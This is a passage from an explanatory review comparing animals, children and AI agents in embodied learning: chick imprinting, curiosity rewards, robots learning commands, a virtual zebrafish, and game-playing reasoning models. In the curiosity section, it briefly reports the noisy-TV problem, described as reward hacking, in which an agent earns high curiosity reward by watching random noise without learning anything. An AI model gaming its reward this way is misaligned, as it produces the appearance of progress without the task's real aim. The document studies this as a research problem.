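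*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study from the same laboratory, replaced the reward for approaching the object with a curiosity reward, which is high when an agent meets something new or hard to predict. All of the chicks came to prefer the object to a blank screen, but only 37 percent of the agents did. The study also found that 87 percent of chicks but only 5 percent of agents could recognise the object from new angles. The agents had the same design and grew up in the same room, yet they differed much more from one another than the chicks did. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning* (Lee, Wood and Wood) also used curiosity to study how imprinting might arise.

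These results support Byrnes's point that a human upbringing would not be enough to make a machine human-like.

### Learning from a chick's point of view

The same laboratory has also trained networks on recorded images, so the networks had no influence over what came next. A script had a virtual chick walk to a random place in the chamber while looking at the object, turn its head in each direction for about ten seconds, and then walk somewhere else. The chick's camera recorded 80,000 images at ten per second, or a little over two hours.

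*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) trained vision transformers on these recordings. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and learns which ones to relate to each other. A convolutional network, the older design, has more built in, because it detects small local patterns and applies the same detectors everywhere in the image. Many researchers thought transformers needed far more data than animals do.

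The transformers received no labels and no reward. They learned from time, on the principle that images a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing. If zₜ is the network's encoding of one image, training reduces

loss = −log [ (e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + e^(sim(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σₖ e^(sim(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here sim measures how alike two encodings are, the sum runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a constant, which the team set to 0.5. Suppose a batch contains an image, the two that followed it and two from other moments. If the first image's similarity is 0.8 to the two that followed and 0 to the others, the loss is 0.18. If the network encodes everything alike, with all four similarities at 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. The network therefore has to encode successive images alike while keeping other images apart. As the virtual chick moves, successive images show the object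 from slightly different positions, a difference the network learns to ignore.

The transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles about as well as the chicks did. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to many more networks. The chicks in this experiment had seen one object rock through a 60-degree range, and the test used 12 such ranges, 11 of them new. Five convolutional networks with different training methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

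Part of such a score comes from a network's design. An untrained convolutional network with 34 layers scored 76.1 percent. The clearest evidence of learning comes from a network with only four layers, which scored 52.5 percent before training, close to chance, and 77.2 percent after learning from successive images.

The networks also did worse on the same views as the chicks. Pandey and colleagues correlated scores across the 12 ranges and found that nearly all the networks that learned from time matched the average chick's pattern of scores as closely as individual chicks did. This comparison is coarser than error consistency because it uses 12 averages instead of individual answers, but the result makes it less likely that the networks reached similar scores in a wholly different way.

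More surprisingly, the networks learned almost as well from a room with a single object as from the ordinary world. When the team trained the same networks on video from cameras that adults wore during daily activities, some did better and others did worse, but the scores were generally similar. Both kinds of recording contained a large number of views. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a newborn animal takes in about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming ten per second and sleep for half of the time. Even a chick that sees only one object therefore gets a great deal of data, though with little variety.

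### Why the watchers did better than the agents

On their face, these results are the reverse of Held and Hein's, because the passive learners succeeded and the active ones failed. But the experiments differ in several other ways:

| | Agents (Garimella and colleagues) | Networks (Pandey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What drove learning | Reward for filling the view with the object | In the closest matches to chicks, the similarity of successive images |
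| Who chose the views | The agent | The researchers' script |
| What was new in the test | Background and viewing angle | Viewing angle only |
| How the researchers measured recognition | Where the agent spent its time | Mainly whether a simple classifier could tell the objects apart |

The training signal can't be the whole explanation. Garimella and colleagues gave one version of the agents a vision network that had already learned from successive images of the chamber, a method close to the one that worked for the passive networks. Those agents still relied largely on the background. A shortage of data is also unlikely to be the cause. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick would take in about 2.2 million images in five days, and the agents with the longest training had 10 million steps.

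Differences between the tests explain more. The passive networks saw their object against plain white, so they had no background picture to confuse it with. After training a network, the researchers also froze it and used labeled images to fit a classifier, a weighted sum of the network's activity that separated the two objects. In the main version of the test, the classifier learned from 11 ranges of views and was tested on the twelfth. Scores fell when it learned from only one range but stayed well above chance. This procedure shows that the information is in the network, but an agent has to find that information, treat it as important and walk to the right screen, all without labels.

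Pandey and colleagues recognised this problem and also tried a test without labels. They trained a second network to reconstruct images of the familiar object from the first network's activity, then compared its errors on the two objects. Reconstructions of the familiar object were better for the convolutional network and for three of the four transformers. This test is closer to what the chicks did, but it still involves no decision about where to go.

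Pak and colleagues' agents help separate the two explanations, since they faced the same new viewing angles as the passive networks but had no distracting backgrounds. Most still failed. Their vision networks were very small, though, and curiosity is an odd substitute for imprinting, because it rewards an agent for finding something new and gives it no lasting reward for staying with something familiar.

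Matching rooms didn't guarantee that chicks and agents saw the same things, because each chose where to look. Garimella and colleagues rewarded agents most when the object filled their view, which may have led them to stand close to the screen and see it from few positions. The script, in contrast, made the virtual chick cover the whole chamber, so the passive networks benefited from exploration that someone else had planned, like the robots that learn from recordings of people.

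This comparison doesn't contradict Held and Hein's conclusion, because their passive kittens failed at guiding their bodies, and nobody tested the passive networks on that. Recognising an object and walking up to it may depend on different kinds of experience. A fair test of control would train one agent to act, replay its exact images to a second, and then give both the same task. None of the chick experiments has this design, which would be a software version of Held and Hein's apparatus.

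### Which experiences matter

Comparing where a model and an animal fail can reveal more than comparing where they succeed. According to *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks that grew up with an ordinary virtual object learned to recognise it, but chicks that grew up with a line drawing of the object did not. This held in three experiments with different objects and ranges of movement. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated the experiments with networks that learned from how images changed over time. The transformers succeeded and failed as the chicks had. The convolutional networks also learned from the line drawings, so they were worse models of the chicks even though they did better at the task.

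If the researchers had used only ordinary objects, both kinds of network would have seemed to learn like chicks. Both had the same experience and training signal, so the difference came from their design. This bears on Cannell's argument that brains and deep networks are essentially the same kind of system, because only one of the two kinds of deep network learned like a chick on this task.

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) examines which parts of a chick's experience matter. People and chicks sort objects mainly by shape. To test whether a network does too, the team showed it 16 objects, made from four shapes in four colours, and measured whether it encoded objects more similarly when they shared a shape or when they shared a colour. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After learning from 80,000 images of a chamber with one rotating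 object, all but the smallest transformer grouped objects by shape, including shapes they had never seen.

The team then removed parts of the experience:

| Change to the recording | Effect on the transformers |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the images | They did not learn shape |
| Remove head movements | They became only partly sensitive to shape |
| Jump between places, with no views on the way | They became only partly sensitive to shape |
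| Jump only nearer and farther | They became only partly sensitive to shape |
| Jump only from side to side | They mostly failed, but one size of network sometimes succeeded |

In the last condition, the team trained ten more networks of the size that had succeeded, and four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten trained on the full recording. So a transformer seems to need the views that a body collects as it moves smoothly through a room, but not a second object. Convolutional networks needed less variety and learned shape in every condition except the shuffled one.

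The failure after shuffling is unsurprising, since a method that learns by treating successive images as alike can hardly work when the order is random. But chicks have the same weakness. Earlier experiments found that they build distorted representations of objects that move too fast, and that they fail simple tests of colour and shape when an object has moved jerkily. This is independent evidence that newborn animals also learn from how images change over time.

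Colour is a bigger problem for the claim that experience alone produced the preference for shape. During training, the software randomly turned some images grey and changed the colours of others, while teaching the network to encode them like neighbouring images. This comes close to training the network to ignore colour. When the team trained transformers on video from adults without altering the colours, the models went on sorting by colour.

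Pandey and colleagues answer that eyes do something similar. The human retina is most sensitive to colour near the centre of gaze and much less so towards the edge. They passed the adults' video through a filter that kept colour only in a small central area, with no other artificial changes, and the larger transformers learned shape. They did not learn it when the coloured area was bigger, although a more realistic model of the retina worked at both sizes tested. This is good evidence that a sensor can change what a network learns from the same scene. But the filter imitated a human eye, so it doesn't explain how chicks come to prefer shape. Pandey and colleagues also say that their ingredients are sufficient but may not be necessary, since networks can learn to see well from still photographs.

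### What a chick already has when it hatches

Giving animals and machines the same experience is most useful for testing claims about inborn knowledge. In 2013 Justin Wood concluded from the chicks' rapid learning that newborn brains come with powerful machinery for recognising objects. He and his colleagues withdrew that conclusion in a 2024 study, after networks without such machinery learned from the same surroundings. They now think that chicks are born with a general ability to learn from how things change over time. The result made the older explanation unnecessary but did not prove the new one, because two systems can learn the same thing from the same data by different methods.

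The match was also incomplete. The virtual chick never saw its own feet or wings, and the recordings did not reproduce what any particular chick had looked at. Real chicks also get some visual training before they hatch, from waves of spontaneous activity in the retina that may help to organise the visual system. A chick on its first day is therefore probably not comparable to a network with random weights.

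Experience seems unable to change some of what chicks know. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) reports that chicks treat hidden objects as continuing to exist even after experience that contradicts this. A network that learned only from the same experience would be expected to learn the opposite. Chicks could be born expecting objects to last and still learn to recognise shapes, but the finding rules out the idea that everything they know comes from experience.

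The laboratory has since given more weight to the body. In *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, a talk given in Frankfurt in March, Samantha Wood (2026) argued that perception and thought can emerge when a flexible, general network is connected to a body with a specialised structure. The laboratory also studies social behaviour. The International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* describes virtual animals that developed a preference for their own group and moved together like shoals of fish, although nobody had given them social knowledge. These results suggest that some social behaviour can arise from learning to predict one's companions, but moving as a shoal requires much less than friendship or empathy does.

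The chick experiments provide limited evidence about motives because of how imprinting works. *Filial Imprinting*, a review of research on chicks, describes the attachment as a product of inborn predispositions and learning. A chick learns from experience which object to follow, but it doesn't have to learn the desire to follow something. Garimella and colleagues wrote that desire into the agents' reward by hand, and when Pak and colleagues relied on curiosity instead, most agents never formed the attachment. This fits Byrnes's view that a learner's surroundings can shape its goals only through drives it already has.

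Chicks are very different from people. Bird and mammal brains share many circuits, and Garimella and colleagues suspect that the two are identical at the level of detail that matters to engineers, but this is a guess. A chick walks and feeds itself within a day of hatching, while a human baby is carried for months. In that respect the baby is more like the kitten in the trolley, except that the people who carry it also respond when it cries, smiles or reaches for something. No chick in these experiments had a companion that responded to it, because its only social contact was a picture on a screen.

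## Curiosity and the course of development

Babies do many things that nobody rewards. Oudeyer and Smith (2016), in *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process*, describe how the psychologist Jean Piaget gave a rattle to a four-month-old. The infant's movements made a noise, the noise excited the infant into moving more, and soon the infant was shaking the rattle deliberately. Older infants, who can predict everything a rattle does, lose interest in it. Oudeyer and Smith argue that this shifting interest helps determine the order of the stages of childhood, because it draws children to each activity when they can learn from it. If they are right, the learning of a machine with a similar interest might follow a course like a child's, even if its other motives were quite different.

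### Rewarding surprise

Engineers imitate this interest with a curiosity reward, like the one that Pak and colleagues gave their virtual chicks. The simplest version needs only a world model. The model predicts the next observation, ô, the agent acts, and the reward is the squared difference between the prediction and what the sensors report, o:

r = (o − ô)²

As a curious agent's model gets better at predicting familiar things, the agent gets less reward from them and has to find something new. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, a 2018 paper, describes agents that learned to play many Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. Games suit this method because designers usually make them so that seeing something new means the player has made progress.

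The trouble is that a prediction can fail for two reasons. The model may not have learned enough yet, or the world may be random. Suppose that an observation is a predictable part g plus random noise with variance σ². The average reward is then

E[r] = (g − ô)² + σ²

Learning shrinks the first term to zero but doesn't change the second, so once an agent has learned everything else, it gets the highest reward from pure noise. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze, which it could do forever without learning anything useful. Researchers usually call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that shows random pictures. When the 2018 team put such a television in a virtual maze, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still found the goal. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024)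 describes watching the television as reward hacking, since the agent earns a high score without gaining useful information.

One remedy is to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error has fallen. Noise then brings no reward, because the error stays the same. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares this rule with rewarding raw error in a grid of 900 squares, 450 of them predictable. The noisy squares show 200 random binary digits on every visit, so even the best possible prediction has an average error of about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, the error on the predictable squares was still 7.11 for agents rewarded for raw error, but had fallen to 2.94 for agents rewarded for progress.

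Another remedy is to have the agent ignore whatever its actions don't affect, which deals with the leaves. But as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, this fails if the agent controls the TV with a remote, because its actions then cause the noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still treats the problem as a reason to design new rewards.

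Rewarding raw prediction error can also distort how a robot moves. In *Learning to See through Action*, Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms to collect images for a vision network. Large movements change the picture more and so tend to produce larger errors, which earn more reward whether or not the network learns anything. The team therefore rewarded only error above the level expected in that situation. Adding raw prediction error to a reward for unfamiliar images improved the network's reconstructions by 6.8 percent over that reward alone, while adding the adjusted error improved them by 14.5 percent.

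### How progress can create stages

Rewarding an agent for progress also gives its learning an order. The agent gets no reward from activities it has mastered or from those that are still too hard. It spends most of its time on whatever it is improving at fastest, then moves on when its progress slows.

Oudeyer and Smith describe this happening with a four-legged robot on an infant's play mat. The robot could turn its head, bite, swing a leg and make sounds. A toy elephant, a hanging toy and another robot that imitated its sounds were nearby. In most runs, the robot began with disorganised movements and then practised one action at a time. Next it directed these actions at objects in ways that could not work, such as making sounds at the elephant. Eventually it bit the elephant, hit the hanging toy and exchanged sounds with the other robot.

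Nobody had programmed this sequence, though an observer could easily have mistaken it for a built-in timetable. Some runs with the same settings reversed stages, much as children vary. But the designers had influenced which activities would be easy to learn first by choosing the robot's basic movements and placing suitable toys within reach.

### What human curiosity rewards

People seem to follow more than one of these rules. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, found evidence that people also track their progress when they are free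 to choose what to practise.

Yet noise attracts people too. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, built a version of the noisy television into a maze of pictures. Participants moved by pressing one of three buttons and had to find a cash prize five times. In one part of the maze, which had 50 pictures, two of the buttons led to another of the 50 at random. The 57 people in the analysis knew that there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the maze almost always led each person to the same prize every time. Those who had found the 2-franc prize kept returning to the random part, where an agent seeking information would have lost interest, and their searches did not get shorter over the four later rounds.

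These people had a reason to keep looking because better prizes existed, but some who had already found the 4-franc prize also explored the random part. A model that rewards novelty, meaning how rarely someone has seen a picture, explained the behaviour better than models based on surprise or information. An agent that lingers over noise may therefore still be like a person.

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and agents in Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools. The adults explored better than the curiosity-driven agents on every measure, even though the adults had at most 20 minutes and the agents had a million steps. However, the adults already had a lifetime's knowledge of trees, tools and food.

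In both people and agents, the variety of situations they encountered rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment, the influence over events that Cannell considers a basic drive, kept rising. The study's 2026 journal version reports that variety, information gain and empowerment were all associated with better exploration in people. This doesn't establish that people were seeking any of them, because a player who makes a pickaxe can do and see more whatever their reason for making it.

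### A curious robot that follows commands

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, tested whether curiosity helps a robot learn what words mean. *Science Advances* published the study in July 2026. The simulated robot looks like a small truck crane, with two driven wheels and a two-jointed arm. It has 16 touch sensors, sensors for the position and speed of its arm, and a camera that records colour and distance in a 16-by-16 grid.

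Each command combines one of six verbs, one of six colours and one of five shapes, as in "push left blue cone". The team used 60 of the 180 possible commands for training and kept the other 120 for testing. In each attempt, the robot had 30 steps to carry out a command in an arena with two objects, and it received a reward if it succeeded. A second "voice", also a string of coded words, named any goal the robot achieved, even if it differed from the command. Ten robots with different random starting points each made 60,000 attempts.

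The policy learned to maximise the future total of three terms, which can be written as

score = r + η D[q(z) ‖ p(z)] + α H(π)

The task reward is r. The middle term is curiosity, in which z stands for the network's hidden summary of its situation. Before an observation, the network has an estimate p(z), based on its memory and its last movement. Afterwards it has a revised estimate q(z). D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate moved:

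D[q ‖ p] = Σ q(z) log (q(z) / p(z))

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to an object rolling, then raises it to 0.9 after the robot bumps into the object. In natural logarithms, D is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probability had already been 0.9 before the bump, D would be 0. The robot's network uses bell curves instead of two options, so the sum becomes an integral.

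The last term, H(π), is the entropy of the policy π. It is high when the policy spreads its probability over many movements, so including it discourages the robot from settling into one habit too soon. The numbers η and α set how much curiosity and variety count. The team used a separate η for each sense and set them all to 0 for robots without curiosity.

The policy gets more reward when D is large, while the world model learns to make D small. The policy therefore seeks experiences that change the network's estimates, and those experiences gradually change the estimates less as the network learns. This reward can also resist noise, because a random picture need not change the network's estimate of its situation, even if the network predicted the picture badly. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, had found that maze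 agents with this reward coped with noise that hindered agents rewarded for raw prediction error.

After 60,000 attempts, the curious robots carried out 85.1 percent of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41 percent for robots without curiosity. The robots without curiosity also learned the skill, but they needed about twice as many attempts, reaching 80.8 percent after 120,000.

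Some of the gain may have come from the second voice. Robots curious about sight, touch and arm position but not about this voice did worse than robots curious about everything. The voice also seems to have been able to name combinations that the team never used as training commands. If so, the robot may already have heard an "untrained" command while doing what it described, even though nobody had rewarded it for following that command.

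The world model may have mattered more than curiosity. A conventional reinforcement learning network without a world model almost always failed when trained on all six verbs, and reached about 59 percent on untrained commands when trained on only three. But that network was also smaller, and the team did not try to show that its design was the best.

The robots learned in some ways like children. They mastered the trained commands well before they could handle new combinations, much as young children use verbs in familiar phrases before using them freely. Halfway through training, the network's encoding of the verbs still depended partly on colour, but by the end it arranged the verbs similarly for every colour. Pushing objects sideways took longest to learn, but the other four actions developed at similar speeds, which only partly supports the idea that simple actions come first.

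With a smaller vocabulary of four verbs, four colours and three shapes, success on untrained commands fell to 29 percent. The team takes this as evidence that a richer set of combinations helps a learner generalise. That may be right, but these robots also trained on only about 16 commands instead of 60, so the drop could be due to having fewer examples.

OIST's *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, an account from the researchers' institute in Okinawa, reports that halfway through training the robots kept knocking objects over, although no task required it. Tinker compares this to play. The team had rewarded the robots for changing their networks' estimates, and knocking an object over is a good way to do that.

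### Exceptions and the U-shaped curve

Children learning English often say "went" correctly, switch to "goed" once they pick up the rule for regular verbs, and later return to "went". Their accuracy with irregular verbs therefore follows a U-shaped curve. To look for the same pattern in a robot, Tinker and colleagues swapped the rewards for two commands, so that the robot was rewarded for being near the green pole when the command was "watch magenta pillar", and vice versa.

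Nine of the ten robots did fairly well on the exceptions at first, then got worse, then improved beyond their early level. All ten robots that trained without the swap improved steadily on the same two commands. The team also examined one robot's internal activity. Midway through training, its network encoded the exceptional "watch" command with the other "watch" commands. By the end, it encoded that command near the "be near" commands, which matched what the robot had to do.

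The robots resemble children less closely in the details. At the end of training, they succeeded on an average of 51 percent of exceptions, ranging from 5 to 90 percent, whereas children normally master common irregular verbs. Children also rarely make the opposite mistake of treating a regular verb as irregular, such as "pang" for "pinged", according to *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018). The robots may have made a similar mistake. They succeeded on 74 percent of ordinary untrained commands with the swap and 85.1 percent without it, which could mean that the exceptions interfered with the rule.

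### Does the curve require a body?

Networks without bodies produced U-shaped curves decades earlier, as Tinker and colleagues acknowledge. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a simple network with no senses, movements or curiosity to turn English verbs into the past tense. *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, a later critique, says that the network's errors during training broadly followed the U-shaped curve seen in children, but that it gave wrong or ambiguous answers for 37 of 86 new verbs. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) adds that networks of that period differed from children in when they overused rules and exceptions. A network can therefore follow a curve similar to children's while making different mistakes.

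Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, found the pattern in an even simpler setting without language. A small network received a number between 0 and 1 and had to give the height of a wave at that point, except in one stretch where the right answer was 0.8 higher than the wave. The network's average answer there rose to about 0.65 above the wave, fell back to 0.43 and then climbed towards 0.8. Meanwhile, its answers elsewhere kept improving. The mixture of training examples never changed, so a change in the data can't have caused the dip.

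The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. It measured about 0.5 when exceptions were 2.5 percent of the examples, and almost vanished when they were 40 percent. The shape of the rule also mattered, since one of the three other curves Sabatelli tried produced almost no dip. Two of the robot's 60 training commands were exceptions, or about 3 percent, so a dip is unsurprising.

Networks with and without bodies produce U-shaped curves, so the curve is weak evidence that children and robots learn alike because both have bodies. It is also weak evidence that curiosity explains the similarity. The team's comparison removed only the exceptions, so it shows that the exceptions caused the dip in the curve. To test the other explanations, researchers could keep the exceptions and remove the curiosity, or replay one robot's experience to a network that controls nothing.

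Tinker and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with children, and Tani told OIST that "The robots are not thinking like children". Their robot has no social interaction, so it can't imitate anyone, follow someone's gaze or ask what a command means. It has no innate biases to help it learn language. It also skips the earlier stages of development. Infants spend at least six months moving, sensing and interacting with people before they show much language, and then progress from single words to pairs, whereas the robot receives commands with a verb, a colour and a shape from its first attempt.

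### A virtual zebrafish that gives up

*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) compared a curious agent with zebrafish larvae in both behaviour and brain activity. The larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record activity throughout the brain. The recordings covered about 300,000 cells, including 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, a type of supporting cell.

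In a 2019 experiment, Mu and colleagues held each fish's head still and showed it moving stripes, as if a current were carrying it backwards. Swimming did not change what the fish saw. The fish would struggle, give up for a while and then try again. Mu and colleagues found that certain astrocytes build up a record of failed effort and eventually trigger a circuit that stops the swimming.

The virtual fish has six body segments, five motorised joints and a camera. Keller and colleagues first trained an agent in water where swimming worked, and kept a frozen copy of the world model it had learned. They then fixed the virtual fish's head in place and trained a new policy there, along with a new world model. The mismatch ε between the two models is roughly the squared difference between their predictions, and the curiosity reward is

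r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatch. A separate penalty discourages effort.

Suppose the mismatch is 4 during swimming, because the old model predicts movement and the new one doesn't, and 0 during rest. After a long swim, the average has risen to about 4 and the reward has fallen to about 0. If the fish then stops, the reward jumps to 4 and fades as the average falls, until swimming becomes worthwhile again. The rule therefore favours switching between effort and rest. The old model stays frozen, so the agent can't exhaust this reward by learning more.

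The team compared this rule with four existing ones, which respectively rewarded prediction error for things the agent can affect, error in predicting the output of a fixed random network, disagreement among three world models, and learning progress. Agents with these rewards changed their behaviour for a time but ended up either always swimming or always resting. Agents with the new rule settled into stable switching between swimming and resting within 10 million steps.

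To compare the agents with real brains, Keller and colleagues averaged activity around the moments when a fish gave up or started again. They matched each recorded cell with the single artificial unit whose activity correlated with it best, which is stricter than using an encoding model. Responses from different fish matched one another almost perfectly, and the agent with the new rule matched the fish nearly as well, so it roughly met the standard that Feather and colleagues proposed, at least on this dataset. It did better than agents with the four rival rewards, an untrained agent and a simple controller that adds up failures and stops at a threshold.

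This is an easier target than it sounds, because averaging around a switch removes much of what differs between fish, and choosing the best match from many units can make a fit look better. The rivals had the same advantage and did worse, so the method can't explain the whole result. But the researchers already knew how the fish behaved and what its astrocytes did, and they designed a reward that favoured this switching and required signals like those in the fish.

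All five kinds of agent had the same body and faced the same stripes but followed different rules, and only one behaved like a fish. This result fits Byrnes's account of drives, but the comparison is imperfect because only the successful agent could draw on a memory of water in which swimming worked.

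## Learning from reward alone and learning from human data

The virtual zebrafish that gave up like a real one had a memory of water in which swimming worked. People start most tasks with far more prior knowledge. They expect ladders to be for climbing and keys to open doors, while a machine that learns from reward alone has to discover both. A machine trained on human text or video has many such expectations before it starts a task. So if such a machine also acts, and it resembles people, the cause could be either the acting or the human data. Video games offer the best comparison so far, because people, reward-trained agents and language models can all play the same games.

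### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a small game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire to reach a princess, and had people play it without instructions. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version whose pictures no longer showed what the objects were, and they needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. An agent with a curiosity reward needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It had no prior knowledge of what the pictures meant, so changing them did not slow it down.

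The team then made a larger game with a key and a door, and hid different kinds of knowledge in different versions. A new group of 120 people played each version.

| What the researchers hid or changed | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| How to climb a ladder | 3.6 |
| What each object is | 4.3 |
| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| What each object is, using misleading pictures such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 |
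| Which surfaces a player can stand on or climb, and which of them are alike | 7.6 |
| What each object is, and which patches are objects at all | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects and surfaces | 20 |

The most general expectations helped people most. Knowing that keys open doors was useful, but knowing that a distinct shape is probably worth investigating was more useful. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire these expectations roughly in order of importance, starting with a basic notion of objects at about two months. Without any of the cues, people wandered almost at random, and many gave up.

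The larger game was too hard for the agent, so the team tested it on altered versions of the small one. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid made no significant difference. But the agent needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The team attributes this to the design of its convolutional network, which builds in the assumption that similar-looking things are similar. An agent that learns from reward alone can therefore still start with assumptions that come from its designers.

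Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, the team hid rewards in empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. This is a small example of Silver and Sutton's argument that human data limits what machines can discover.

### People, reasoning models and reward-trained agents

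Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023), in *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, recorded the brain activity of 32 people who were learning unfamiliar games. Each person played six games of nine levels, with one minute per level. In one game, the player had to push boxes into deadly holes to clear a way to a key, then take the key to a door. The key, the door and the holes were shown only as coloured squares, so players had to work out the rules by seeing what happened. They didn't have the familiar pictures that helped Dubey and colleagues' players, but they could still draw on the general expectation that distinct shapes are objects.

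Tomov and colleagues wanted to know whether the brain learns something like a theory of each game. They compared its activity with an agent called EMPA, which *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) describes. EMPA considers possible rules, such as "touching a red square is fatal", and revises their probabilities as it plays:

P(rules | events) ∝ P(events | rules) × P(rules)

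If EMPA touches a red square and survives, it sharply lowers the probability of the rule that red is fatal, because survival is very unlikely under that rule. It explores by looking for events from which it would learn most about the rules it is unsure of, and plans by simulating moves under the rules it has inferred. Tomov and colleagues found representations of such theories in prefrontal regions of the brain, and these representations strengthened briefly when the theory changed.

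In May 2026, Botos and colleagues used the same recordings to compare people with eight reasoning models, two reward-trained agents and EMPA. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. At every step, these eight received a written list of the coloured objects and their positions, along with their own earlier moves and reasoning. Their weights did not change during play. The reward-trained agents learned each game from scratch.

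DDQN, the simpler of the reward-trained agents, shows why learning from scratch is slow. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a*)

where a* is the action that currently looks best in s′. Information about a win therefore spreads backwards gradually through the moves that led to it, and there is nothing to spread until the agent has scored. The other agent, EfficientZero, also learns a world model and uses it to look ahead.

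| Player | Distance from people in steps to first win | Share of levels solved | Median steps to win again |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | – | 40 |

The distance is the earth mover's distance between learning times. If these values are natural logarithms, 0.28 means that learning times typically differ by a factor of about 1.3, and 3.07 means a factor of more than 20. The closest reasoning model was DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the older DeepSeek V3.2 solved the most levels. The solve rates are only roughly comparable, because people moved on after a minute and machines had to win twice in a row to advance.

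EfficientZero did better than its score suggests, because the score includes its practice on easier warm-up levels. On the nine main levels, its median time to a first win, averaged across the games, was 173 steps, compared with 73 for people and 4,657 for DDQN. EfficientZero's medians leave out levels it never solved. Still, a reward-trained agent could come fairly close to human speed after practising on suitable earlier levels, so human data isn't the only possible source of a head start.

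Like the reasoning models, EMPA had knowledge from people, but it got this from its programmers, while they got theirs mainly from text. It learned from no human text or recordings, yet it took about as long as people to learn the games and solved almost as many levels as the best reasoning model. Its programmers had given it a simulator and the vocabulary of objects, contacts and goals in which the games are written. The 2021 paper compares this vocabulary to the basic intuitive theories that help infants learn so quickly.

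### Replaying the winning route

Some reasoning models took longer than people to win a level again because they replayed every move of their first win. If a model had tried a locked door before fetching the key, it would go to the door first again on its next attempt, even if it had already written that it could go straight to the key. In levels where other characters moved unpredictably, the smaller models also failed to react when a character was somewhere new.

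Nobody would expect this from a person who understood the level. But the behavior was weaker in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it doesn't seem to be an inevitable result of learning from text.

Botos and colleagues also tested the models with their reasoning switched off, so that they saw only earlier observations and moves. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 18 percent of levels this way, down from 65 percent with reasoning. The eight models solved between 13 and 31 percent without reasoning, about the same as DDQN's 28 percent. The reasoning is in human language, but companies typically improve it by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The closest match to human learners therefore came from systems that had learned from both human data and reward, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

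### The match with brain activity

The reasoning models also predicted brain activity much better than the other machines. The strongest reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10 in visual areas, while the best reward-trained agent stayed below 0.015. The gaps were smaller in regions involved in planning, movement and reward. An untrained language model scored about as well as the trained game-playing agents.

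EMPA scored poorly too, although it had learned the games at a human pace. Its low score may be partly due to how it was measured, because the researchers could include only EMPA's current theory of the rules, not its exploration or planning.

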